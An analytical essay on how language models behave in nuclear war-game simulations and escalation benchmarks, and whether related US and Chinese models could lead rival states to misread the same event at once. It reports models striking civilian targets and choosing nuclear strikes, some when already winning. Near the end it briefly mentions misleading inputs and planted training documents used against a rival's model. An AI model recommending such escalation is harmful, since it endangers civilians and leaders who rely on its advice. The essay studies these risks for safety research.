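All three models tended to escalate, but the game's rules rewarded escalation. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Three unrelated models could therefore all have escalated in response to the same incentive.

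*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 simulations of an air conflict, run with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. All three models struck civilian targets, which the laws of war forbid. In each simulation, six states chose three actions per turn for 14 turns, from a list of 30 that included messages, cyber operations and strikes on military, dual-use and purely civilian targets. Using casualty figures from past attacks, Drinkall estimated that the average strike on a civilian or dual-use target would kill 16.5 civilians in the early turns and 27.7 in the late ones.

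All six states in one simulation ran on the same model, much like a crisis in which every government has bought from one provider. But the study included no games with a mix of models, so it cannot show whether sharing a model made the violence worse.

### How much the models differ

The same experiments also found large differences. In Drinkall's simulations, Llama chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes and Gemini 0.90. Payne's results differed by model too:

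| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached strategic nuclear threats | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Average forecast of the opponent's move | 6 points too high | 55 points too high | 43 points too low |

These percentages come from only 14 plays per model, counting both sides of the game that each played against itself. The first row compares 12, 11 and 9 plays, and those differences could easily be chance. GPT-5.2 reached strategic nuclear war twice, both times because random accidents that Payne built into the game made a chosen action more extreme. Deadlines made a bigger difference than the choice of model. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six open-ended plays and in all eight with a deadline.

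The last row is the most relevant to warning, because forecasts can be checked against what the opponent actually did. On a scale up to 1,000, GPT-5.2 tended to expect too little force and Gemini too much. In a warning centre, the first bias would lead to missed attacks and the second to false alarms. This is mildly encouraging for a ministry that wants two models with different weaknesses. But the models were forecasting different opponents in different games, so the averages don't measure how often two models would misjudge the same move.

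### Are Chinese models more hawkish?

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, and the company Scale AI have tested American and Chinese models on much larger sets of questions. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 400 scenarios, varying the countries involved to produce 66,473 questions. In one scenario, a state has declared a border treaty void and must either accept the existing border or send troops to occupy the disputed area. Some also offered a threat of force as a middle option. The researchers measured how often each model chose each option.

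The models differed significantly only on escalation. Alibaba's Qwen2 and the smaller version of Meta's Llama 3.1 were the most escalatory, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the least. The smaller Llama chose to use force at a 26 percent higher rate than the larger version, so models from one provider can differ as much as models from different countries.

In April 2025, CSIS's *Hawkish AI?* added the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and warned that it shared Qwen2's hawkish tendency. But DeepSeek's choices also resembled those of two American models, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and the small Llama, so the results do not divide neatly by country.

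*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, makes a national divide look even less likely. It tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3, on 151 scenarios. The 76 escalation scenarios offered five choices: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The main measure, the share of answers that were either nuclear option, ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for Zhipu's GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats, and every model chose nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time.

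Of the 28 possible pairs of models, 27 differed significantly in their choices on escalation. But no pair differed on whether a state should acquire nuclear weapons, because every model advised against it at least 99 percent of the time.

These August results also undercut two claims in a May CSIS commentary, *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*. It reported that DeepSeek recommended nuclear use more than 10 percent of the time, and that DeepSeek and Qwen favoured proliferation significantly more than other models. The August paper is the better source because it documents its methods and results in full.

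One apparently shared bias was not consistent across benchmarks either. In the 2025 benchmark, models tended to recommend more force to the United States and Britain than to China and Russia. In the nuclear benchmark, the United States had the lowest average rate of nuclear choices, at 10 percent, and North Korea the highest, at 31 percent. The two benchmarks used different models, scenarios and choices, so nobody can say which difference caused the reversal. A ministry should not assume that a bias found in one set of questions will appear in another.

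### Closer to the same cases

A few results show how different models respond to the same situation, which bears more directly on common-mode failure. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models from six providers a single decision. Each model advised a nuclear-armed state in the last round of a contest against a rival that could not retaliate. Launching always guaranteed victory, and Touchent told the models that the leadership expected to win. Touchent varied whether the state was losing, level or already winning, wrote the prompt in four languages (English, Japanese, French and Portuguese), and ran each combination 30 times.

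Prompted in English, GPT-5.2, France's Mistral Large 3 and China's Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 launched a nuclear strike in every run where the state was already winning and did not need one. Buying from four companies in three countries would have made no difference in that situation. But three models from one company differed widely when the two sides were level. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 33 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 in none.

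The agreement between providers is striking, but it covers only three situations, and the rules again rewarded force. Calling the launches errors also requires a moral judgement that Touchent deliberately left out of the instructions.

Two rival governments that put the same question to the same model in their own languages might get different advice. Claude Sonnet's launch rate in the level contest fell from 93 percent in English to 17 percent in Japanese. The effect appeared only in some of the models that already hesitated in English, and Touchent did not test Chinese or Russian.

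In the nuclear benchmark, Jensen and colleagues added sentences stating that the crisis threatened the state's survival and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. The share of nuclear choices rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, but the other five models showed no significant change. Similar wording in an intelligence summary might push some American and Chinese tools toward nuclear options at the same time.

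The same model's answers also vary between runs. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, shuffling the options, and a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

This randomness affects how often two copies of one model would agree. Suppose a model chooses a nuclear option in 20 percent of its answers. If it always does so on the same fifth of the prompts, two copies given the same prompt will both choose one 20 percent of the time. If it has a 20 percent chance of doing so on every prompt, both copies will choose one only 4 percent of the time. DeepSeek probably falls between these cases, because 78 percent of its nuclear answers came from prompts on which it gave a non-nuclear answer in another run.

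Disagreement between these copies should not count as diversity. The researchers used a setting that makes answers vary, and a military customer might well choose a more predictable one. The copies would then disagree less often, but any weakness they shared would remain.

### The objection to AI war games

Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, a War on the Rocks article, that treating games between models as war games is a category error. War games exist to study human judgement under pressure, including the reasons players give afterwards. A game with no people in it provides data about language models, but little evidence of how leaders would behave in a nuclear crisis.

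This is a good reason not to read Payne's 95 percent as a forecast of nuclear war. The objection is much weaker when the question is whether two AI tools would give the same bad advice, because researchers then need to measure how models behave. Panda and Reddie themselves accept that such games can teach us about models.

The objection is partly right. Officers might ignore a tool's advice, and games between models cannot show how often they would. The format of the prompt can also shape the advice. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of the escalation prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers, though most of the alternatives they proposed resembled an option already on the list.

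Panda and Reddie also suggest why models might share a tendency to escalate. Classic works on nuclear strategy dwell on threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in order to deter others. Strategists have written much less about backing down or accepting defeat.

That explanation is plausible but untested, and shared training text cannot fully explain the models' choices. The models in the nuclear benchmark presumably all learned from much of the same literature, yet GLM chose nuclear options almost three times as often as ERNIE.

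### The missing experiment

All these studies asked models what a state should do, but a warning officer first has to decide what has happened. A model that favours force could still be good at recognising a false alarm, and a cautious one could mistake a satellite launch for an attack. Apart from Payne's forecasts, the models' responses also can't be checked against right answers, so there is no way to count errors. Jensen and colleagues have released their models' responses, so others could check whether models choose nuclear options on the same prompts, but that would measure agreement rather than error.

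A direct test would give models ambiguous warning data about events whose true cause the researchers know:

1. **Write the events.** Each file would combine sensor reports with intelligence, some of it missing or misleading. Harmless events would include exercises, space launches and equipment faults, and the rest would be simulated attacks. Famous false alarms would be poor material, because the models have probably read about them.
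2. **Write a version for each side.** Two rivals would see the same event through their own sensors, in their own languages. A rocket launched by a third country would work well, since each side might blame the other.
3. **Choose the pairs.** Some pairs would be two copies of one model, some would share a base model or a distillation teacher, and some would have no known connection. Conventional warning software and human analysts would provide a comparison.
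4. **Equalise the tendencies.** Each model would estimate the probability of an attack. Researchers would set each model's alarm threshold so that all of them had the same false-alarm rate on their own. Otherwise two hawkish models would share many false alarms simply because each raised so many.
5. **Count joint errors.** Researchers would count joint false alarms and joint misses separately.

Comparing how often related and unrelated pairs of models fail together would be much more useful to a defence ministry than another average escalation rate. If related pairs failed together more often, their shared origins would be the likely cause. If both kinds failed together equally often, buying from an unrelated provider would offer little extra protection.

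Payne's games could provide an easy first test. Accidents occurred in 86 percent of them, and the opponent saw only the more extreme action, without learning that it was unintended. Researchers could show many models the same moments from these games, ask whether each move was deliberate, and compare how often related and unrelated models misjudged the same move.

The full test would need many more events. Researchers would need about 2,300 harmless events to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a joint false-alarm rate of 1 percent from one of 2 percent, if they treated the two kinds of pair as separate samples. Adding an equal number of attacks and running every event five times on each of eight models would produce 184,000 answers, fewer than half the number that Jensen and colleagues collected. Writing the events would be the hard part, because the nuclear benchmark has only 151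 basic scenarios, and thousands of variations on a few events would not replace thousands of different ones.

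## Rival states with related models: could both misread at once?

A comparison of related and unrelated models would be most useful if it covered the models the United States and China use. Those models could be related through shared weights, shared training text or distillation, and the public evidence differs greatly from one link to another.

### How closely related are the two sides' models?

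Two tools are most closely related when they run on the same weights. The closest public example between rival states is Meta's Llama. The Chinese prototype ChatBIT is based on Llama, and in November 2024 Meta announced that American defence agencies and contractors could use Llama too. But no public evidence shows that rival armed forces use the same weights in working tools. The Pentagon's portal offers Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, while most of the Chinese tenders that Reuters described named DeepSeek.

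Developers in both countries collect text from the public web, so their models almost certainly share some training text, though the amount is hard to measure. The Chinese models in Chen's study failed the same 17 mathematics problems as the American ones. Models from the two countries can therefore fail on the same problems, but the cause could be the difficulty of the problems rather than shared training text.

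In September 2026, three American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of using distillation to copy American models' abilities. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleges that the companies have extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024. It calls distillation the core of their development strategy and says that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. It also names specific pairs of models, alleging, for example, that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

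If the accusation is right, some of the models that one side's armed forces want were distilled from models that the other side's want. But the general accusation is more credible than the advisory's exact list of source models. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, while the advisory dates the distillation for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 to between late 2024 and mid-2025.

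*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce called the US allegations of distillation groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on them. A spokesperson also described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The ministry's response was a clearer denial of wrongdoing than of distillation itself.

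Reuters then reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry. Its report, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), gives an example from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

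That argument is about where Chinese models got their abilities. For nuclear warning, it matters whether they also picked up American models' mistakes, and neither side has published evidence on that. The advisory lists skills such as programming, mathematics, legal work and writing, but not military intelligence. Visible mistakes can pass to a student model through the teacher model's answers, while hidden traits pass only weakly between different base models. A Chinese tool may therefore have inherited some general habits of reasoning from an American model, but probably not a detailed picture of how a missile brigade behaves.

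Researchers could use the advisory's list to test whether distillation passes on errors. If it does, Kimi K3 should share more wrong answers with Claude Fable 5 than with equally accurate models that Moonshot is not accused of copying.

The advisory recommends that American companies subtly alter their answers when they suspect distillation, to make the copying less useful. This might make the two countries' models less alike, but it could also unintentionally put errors into a model that a nuclear rival later uses for intelligence work. The United States would not be safer if Chinese officers received worse assessments during a crisis.

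### How one event could alarm both sides

Suppose two nuclear states, A and B, are in a standoff at sea. Neither has put a foundation model into its missile warning system, but both intelligence staffs use tools built on related models. An abandoned rocket stage then breaks up in orbit.

1. In the first 20 minutes, fragments disable one of A's communications satellites and one of B's. Neither government announces its loss.
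2. At minute 40, each staff asks its tool for the likely cause. Both models have learned from decades of writing about wars that open with attacks on satellites, and both rank sabotage by the rival above debris.
3. At hour two, each government takes what it considers a precaution. A sends bomber crews to their aircraft, and B moves mobile missiles out of their garrisons.
4. At hour four, each side detects the other's preparations. Analysts compare the times and find that the rival started moving before it could have seen their own forces move. They conclude that it was not reacting to them and must have had plans of its own.
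5. At hour six, both sides raise readiness again, this time in response to each other.
6. At hour eight, an infrared satellite reports an ambiguous source of heat. On an ordinary day, officers would expect a false alarm and wait for radar. Now they have several hours of intelligence pointing to an attack.

The analysts make the crucial mistake at hour four, when they reason as if the two sides' errors were independent. Both sides were responding to the debris, and neither knew that the other had lost a satellite. If the errors had been independent, the analysts' reasoning would have been sound, because a rival that prepares for war unprovoked probably has a reason.

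People could make the same mistake without AI, as American commanders did in 1967 when they took a solar storm for jamming. Related models would make it more likely that both staffs favoured the same wrong explanation within the same hour. A report from a civilian debris-tracking service or a phone call in which one government mentioned its lost satellite could stop the process.

### Two accounts of interacting alerts

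The fear that one state's alert could prompt a rival's, and so on in turn, long predates foundation models. In *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983), the political scientist Paul Bracken argued that American and Soviet forces were so closely coupled that they behaved almost like a single system. Each side's sensors quickly detected the other's precautions, and each precaution could prompt another. Bracken compared this to the mobilisations of 1914. In this account, war can approach over hours or days without any false missile warning.

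*The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993), by the former missile launch officer Bruce Blair, concentrates on the last few minutes before a decision to launch. Both superpowers doubted that their command systems would survive a first strike, so they prepared to launch on warning, before the enemy's missiles landed. Leaders would have to re-estimate the chance of attack as each sensor report arrived, and those who already expected an attack would need much less evidence to believe one was under way.

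The example of A and B follows Bracken's account until hour six and Blair's at hour eight. Shared models are more likely to contribute in the way Bracken described, because armed forces already use them to interpret intelligence. They could then affect the last few minutes in Blair's account by raising officers' expectation of an attack before any sensor reports one.

History gives only limited support to the idea of a spiral. The United States raised the alert level of its nuclear forces during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 and again during a war in the Middle East in 1973. The Soviet Union did not respond with a comparable alert of its long-range forces either time, which is a good reason to doubt that one alert automatically causes another. But neither crisis involved both sides independently concluding that the other was about to attack, so the record contains no real test of simultaneous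 misreading.

### When both sides are wrong

A joint alarm is only one way for two states to misjudge an event. An alarm can also be one-sided, as in January 1995, when Russian radar crews detected a Norwegian research rocket and feared it might be a missile fired from a submarine, while the United States had no reason for alarm. The Federation of American Scientists' *Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) News* reports missile expert John Pike's warning that a scientific rocket launched near Russia could have set off a disastrous response.

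In a joint miss, both states overlook something dangerous, such as a local commander moving missiles without permission. Neither side's behaviour then alerts the other, so the mistake could last until there is little time to correct it.

Two states can also read a situation in opposite ways. State A might mistake state B's exercise for preparations to attack, and move its own forces in response. B might then dismiss that movement as a bluff and continue the exercise, which A would take as confirmation. Unrelated models might produce this more often than related ones, so a government is not necessarily safest when its rival's tools are as different as possible from its own.

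The balance between joint and one-sided alarms depends on how the errors are correlated. Suppose each state wrongly raises readiness after a share p of harmless but ambiguous events, and the correlation between these errors is ρ. The chance that both do so after the same event is

J = p² + ρp(1 − p)

and the chance that at least one does is 2p − J. If p is 1 percent, 10,000 such events would produce these results:

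| Correlation (ρ) | Both sides alarmed | Only one side alarmed | At least one side alarmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 198 | 199 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 196 | 198 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 178 | 189 |
| 0.5 | 51 | 99 | 150 |

At a correlation of 0.1, events that alarm both sides are 11 times more common than under independence, while events that alarm at least one side are 5 percent rarer. Each state's own false-alarm rate is the same in every row, so neither government could detect the difference by testing only its own tools.

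Correlation between the two states' false alarms makes war more likely only if a joint alarm is more than twice as dangerous as a one-sided alarm, because each extra joint alarm replaces two one-sided ones. If a joint alarm is 20 times as dangerous, a correlation of 0.1 increases the total danger by about 80 percent. If the two are equally dangerous, the same correlation reduces the total danger by 5 percent.

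A joint false alarm is likely to be much more than twice as dangerous as a false alarm in one state, because signs of alarm in a rival reinforce an error that its calm would have helped to correct. Suppose that after a false alarm, A's officers put the chance of an attack at 1 percent. They then check whether B has raised its readiness, as they would expect it to do before 90 percent of real attacks. If B has not, their estimate falls to about 0.1 percent. If B has, and the officers believe that it does so by mistake in only 1 percent of harmless events, they multiply the odds of an attack by 0.9/0.01, or 90, which raises their estimate to 48 percent.

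With a correlation of 0.1, however, B is also alarmed during 11 percent of A's false alarms. The officers should multiply the odds by about 8, which gives an estimate of about 8 percent. B's officers could make the same mistake about A.

B's higher readiness is even weaker evidence of an attack once B has had time to see A's forces move. If B answers half of A's precautions with its own, its higher readiness should raise A's estimate of the odds of an attack by a factor of less than two. Officers therefore need to know when B began raising its readiness, but even a start before A's forces moved is weak evidence of an attack if both sides might have misread the same event.

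### Why the same model might not give the same reading

The table overstates AI's contribution because two rivals' errors would be correlated even without related models. A crisis makes both sides nervous at once, and some events are hard for everyone to interpret. Suppose these causes already produce a correlation of 0.05 and related models raise it to 0.06. Joint alarms then increase from about six to about seven in 10,000 events, which is far less than an elevenfold increase.

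Many differences between the two sides also weaken any shared tendency. A and B would have different satellites, radars and informants. In the debris example, the side with better tracking of objects in orbit might identify the cause first. The two sides would also give their tools different instructions and adapt them using their own secret archives, although these would help little with an event as strange as two satellites failing on the same day.

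Nuclear doctrine affects how a state responds to a mistaken assessment. China has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, while the United States has made no such pledge and keeps some of its missiles ready to launch within minutes. The same mistake could lead one government to disperse its missiles and the other to do nothing visible, in which case they would not both see the other seem to confirm their fears.

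The effect of a shared bias can depend on who uses the model. If a model tends to treat the user's opponent as hostile, it would exaggerate the Chinese threat in Washington and the American threat in Beijing, so both sides would be alarmed. If it tends to portray China as aggressive whoever is asking, it would still exaggerate the Chinese threat in Washington, but in Beijing it might overestimate China's own willingness to fight and have little effect on judgments of American intentions. A bias against a particular country therefore tends to alarm only one side. CSIS's tests don't show which kind of bias is stronger, because the differences between countries changed from one benchmark to the next.

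These objections make simultaneous misreading much less likely than a comparison of the two models alone would suggest. Some added correlation remains, and in the table even 0.01 doubles the number of joint alarms between otherwise independent states. Whether the models add that much in practice is unknown.

### Could similar models help rivals cooperate?

Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors explored a possible benefit of similarity in *Similarity-based Cooperative Equilibrium* (2023). They studied the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. In their version, the players are computer programs, and each first receives a single number that measures how different the two are.

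Suppose each program cooperates if the difference between them is small and betrays otherwise. A designer who substitutes a program that always betrays gains nothing, because the difference grows and the other program betrays too. Oesterheld and co-authors proved that giving the programs a single number for how much they differ allows the same cooperative outcomes as letting them read each other's code. In their experiments, simple neural networks also learned to cooperate this way.

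Two rivals deciding whether to raise readiness face a somewhat similar choice, since each might prefer to be ready while the other is not, but both are safer if neither prepares. If they knew their tools were similar, advice to stand down in one capital would be some evidence that the other was getting the same advice. However, the theorem requires a trustworthy measure of similarity, and nuclear states hide their tools. It also applies to programs that make the decision themselves, whereas in nuclear states the leaders decide. Similarity also doesn't correct factual mistakes. If both tools wrongly attributed the loss of the satellites to the rival, they would be advising leaders who thought the other side had already attacked.

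A more practical benefit is prediction. If B used an openly released model, A could download it, describe a planned exercise as B would see it, and check whether the model took the exercise for an attack. A could then change the exercise or give more notice. The prediction would be rough, because A would not have B's secret data or instructions. An aggressor could use the same method to design a deception.

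### Russian officers in Colorado

The United States and Russia once prepared together for a fault that might have affected both countries' warning systems at once. Many older computers stored only the last two digits of the year, and engineers worried that on 1 January 2000 these machines would read the year as 1900 and malfunction. This was a common-mode fault in the strict sense, because programmers in many countries had used the same shortcut.

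In September 1998 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to create a permanent joint warning centre in Russia. *Russia, U.S. to Set Up Joint Early Warning Center* (Garamone, 1999) reports that the two countries could not build it before the end of 1999, and that Washington proposed a temporary centre in Colorado Springs because it was concerned about Russia's computers. Russia accepted in February 1999.

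The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia to Jointly Staff Missile Center* described plans for the Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability, a room at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado with a secure telephone line to Russia. If the Russian warning system malfunctioned, officers in Russia could call their colleagues at the centre and ask what the American sensors showed. The Arms Control Association reported that the centre finished testing in late November.

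Blair told The Washington Times (1999) that the date fault made a false signal more likely to trigger a launch, but that the systems would probably fail safely. The Pentagon maintained that there was no chance of a deadly miscalculation.

Each crew had three American officers, three Russian officers and two American military translators. They watched data from NORAD and were to consult each other and share their findings with Moscow if they saw signs of a launch anywhere. "What we really are is a fusion center between Moscow and Cheyenne Mountain," a crew commander told the Los Angeles Times (2000). Nineteen Russian officers sat beside American personnel over the new year, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Joint Russian-U.S. Military Effort Reflects Ongoing Tensions*, even though the two governments were quarrelling over Russia's war in Chechnya. The night passed without a nuclear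 false alarm.

The night was uneventful, so we cannot know whether the centre would have stopped one, but the design was sound for its main purpose. If the date fault had put false missiles on Russian screens, Moscow could have checked them against American data, which had not passed through the faulty computers. The centre offered much less protection against an American fault, because both countries' officers were looking at NORAD's data. A false attack like the one in 1979 could have appeared to all of them at once.

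A permanent centre was supposed to make the exchange two-way. In June 2000 the United States and Russia signed an agreement to share continuous, nearly real-time information from their early-warning sensors. Blair, who had helped promote the idea, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *US and Russia nukes* that the two systems would perform 20 to 70 percent better together than alone. Russian radars between the Baltic and Azerbaijan, for example, could detect launches in the Middle East that American satellites were also watching.

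The Joint Data Exchange Center never opened. The governments chose a building on the outskirts of Moscow, but Russia wanted the United States to pay taxes on imported equipment and accept liability for the construction. A Pentagon official quoted by Fox News, apparently in 2001, hoped to start testing by the end of 2002 if the governments could settle these issues. A leaked U.S. State Department cable, *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008), shows that lawyers from both countries were still negotiating over liability eight years after the agreement.

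The permanent centre is the closer precedent for dealing with a shared fault in AI models. The temporary centre had a fixed deadline, a fault that everyone understood and a building on an existing American base, whereas a shared fault in AI models has no known date, and officials may not learn of it until it has misled them. The precedent is discouraging because the two governments agreed on the permanent centre's purpose and had already run a smaller version, but still let it fail over taxes and liability.

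### What Washington and Beijing could tell each other

On 26 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would report.

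In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that after the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

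Human involvement would rule out a machine starting a war by itself. It would not prevent both states from misreading at once. In the example of A and B, both misread even though people made every decision. Each side could more usefully promise that its officers will always have some evidence that no AI model has processed.

If a government already knew that a tool had failed, it could use the incident channel to explain that a faulty assessment had caused its forces to move and that it was calling them back. Either country could also pass on a warning about a fault in a widely used open model. But at hour four of the example, neither government would know that it was having an AI incident. Each would believe that it was watching its rival prepare for war, and might never think of using a channel meant for AI.

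Ordinary military communication would therefore matter more at that point. At the same summit, the two countries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The most useful message in the example would have been "we have lost a satellite too", and sending it would have required no agreement about AI. The two countries could promise to report unexplained satellite failures quickly, along with exercises and space launches.

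Rival states could better estimate how likely their systems are to fail together if each listed the models it uses, but both have strong reasons to keep this secret. An enemy that knew which model a state used could buy access to it or download it and search for inputs that mislead it, or plant documents for its next version to be trained on. Each government would also have to trust a list it could not check, since an army can rename a model after adapting it. Because of the distillation dispute, a Chinese official who named a model on the American list might also appear to confirm the accusation.

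The two governments can learn a good deal about shared errors without telling each other which models they use. Most of the likely Chinese models have openly released weights, so American researchers can run them on simulated warning events beside the Pentagon's own tools and count the events that both misread. Chinese researchers would find this harder with closed American models, but the advisory accuses Chinese companies of finding ways to send those models millions of requests. Each country could run these tests in secret and teach its officers how much a rival's alarm should add to their confidence in their own.
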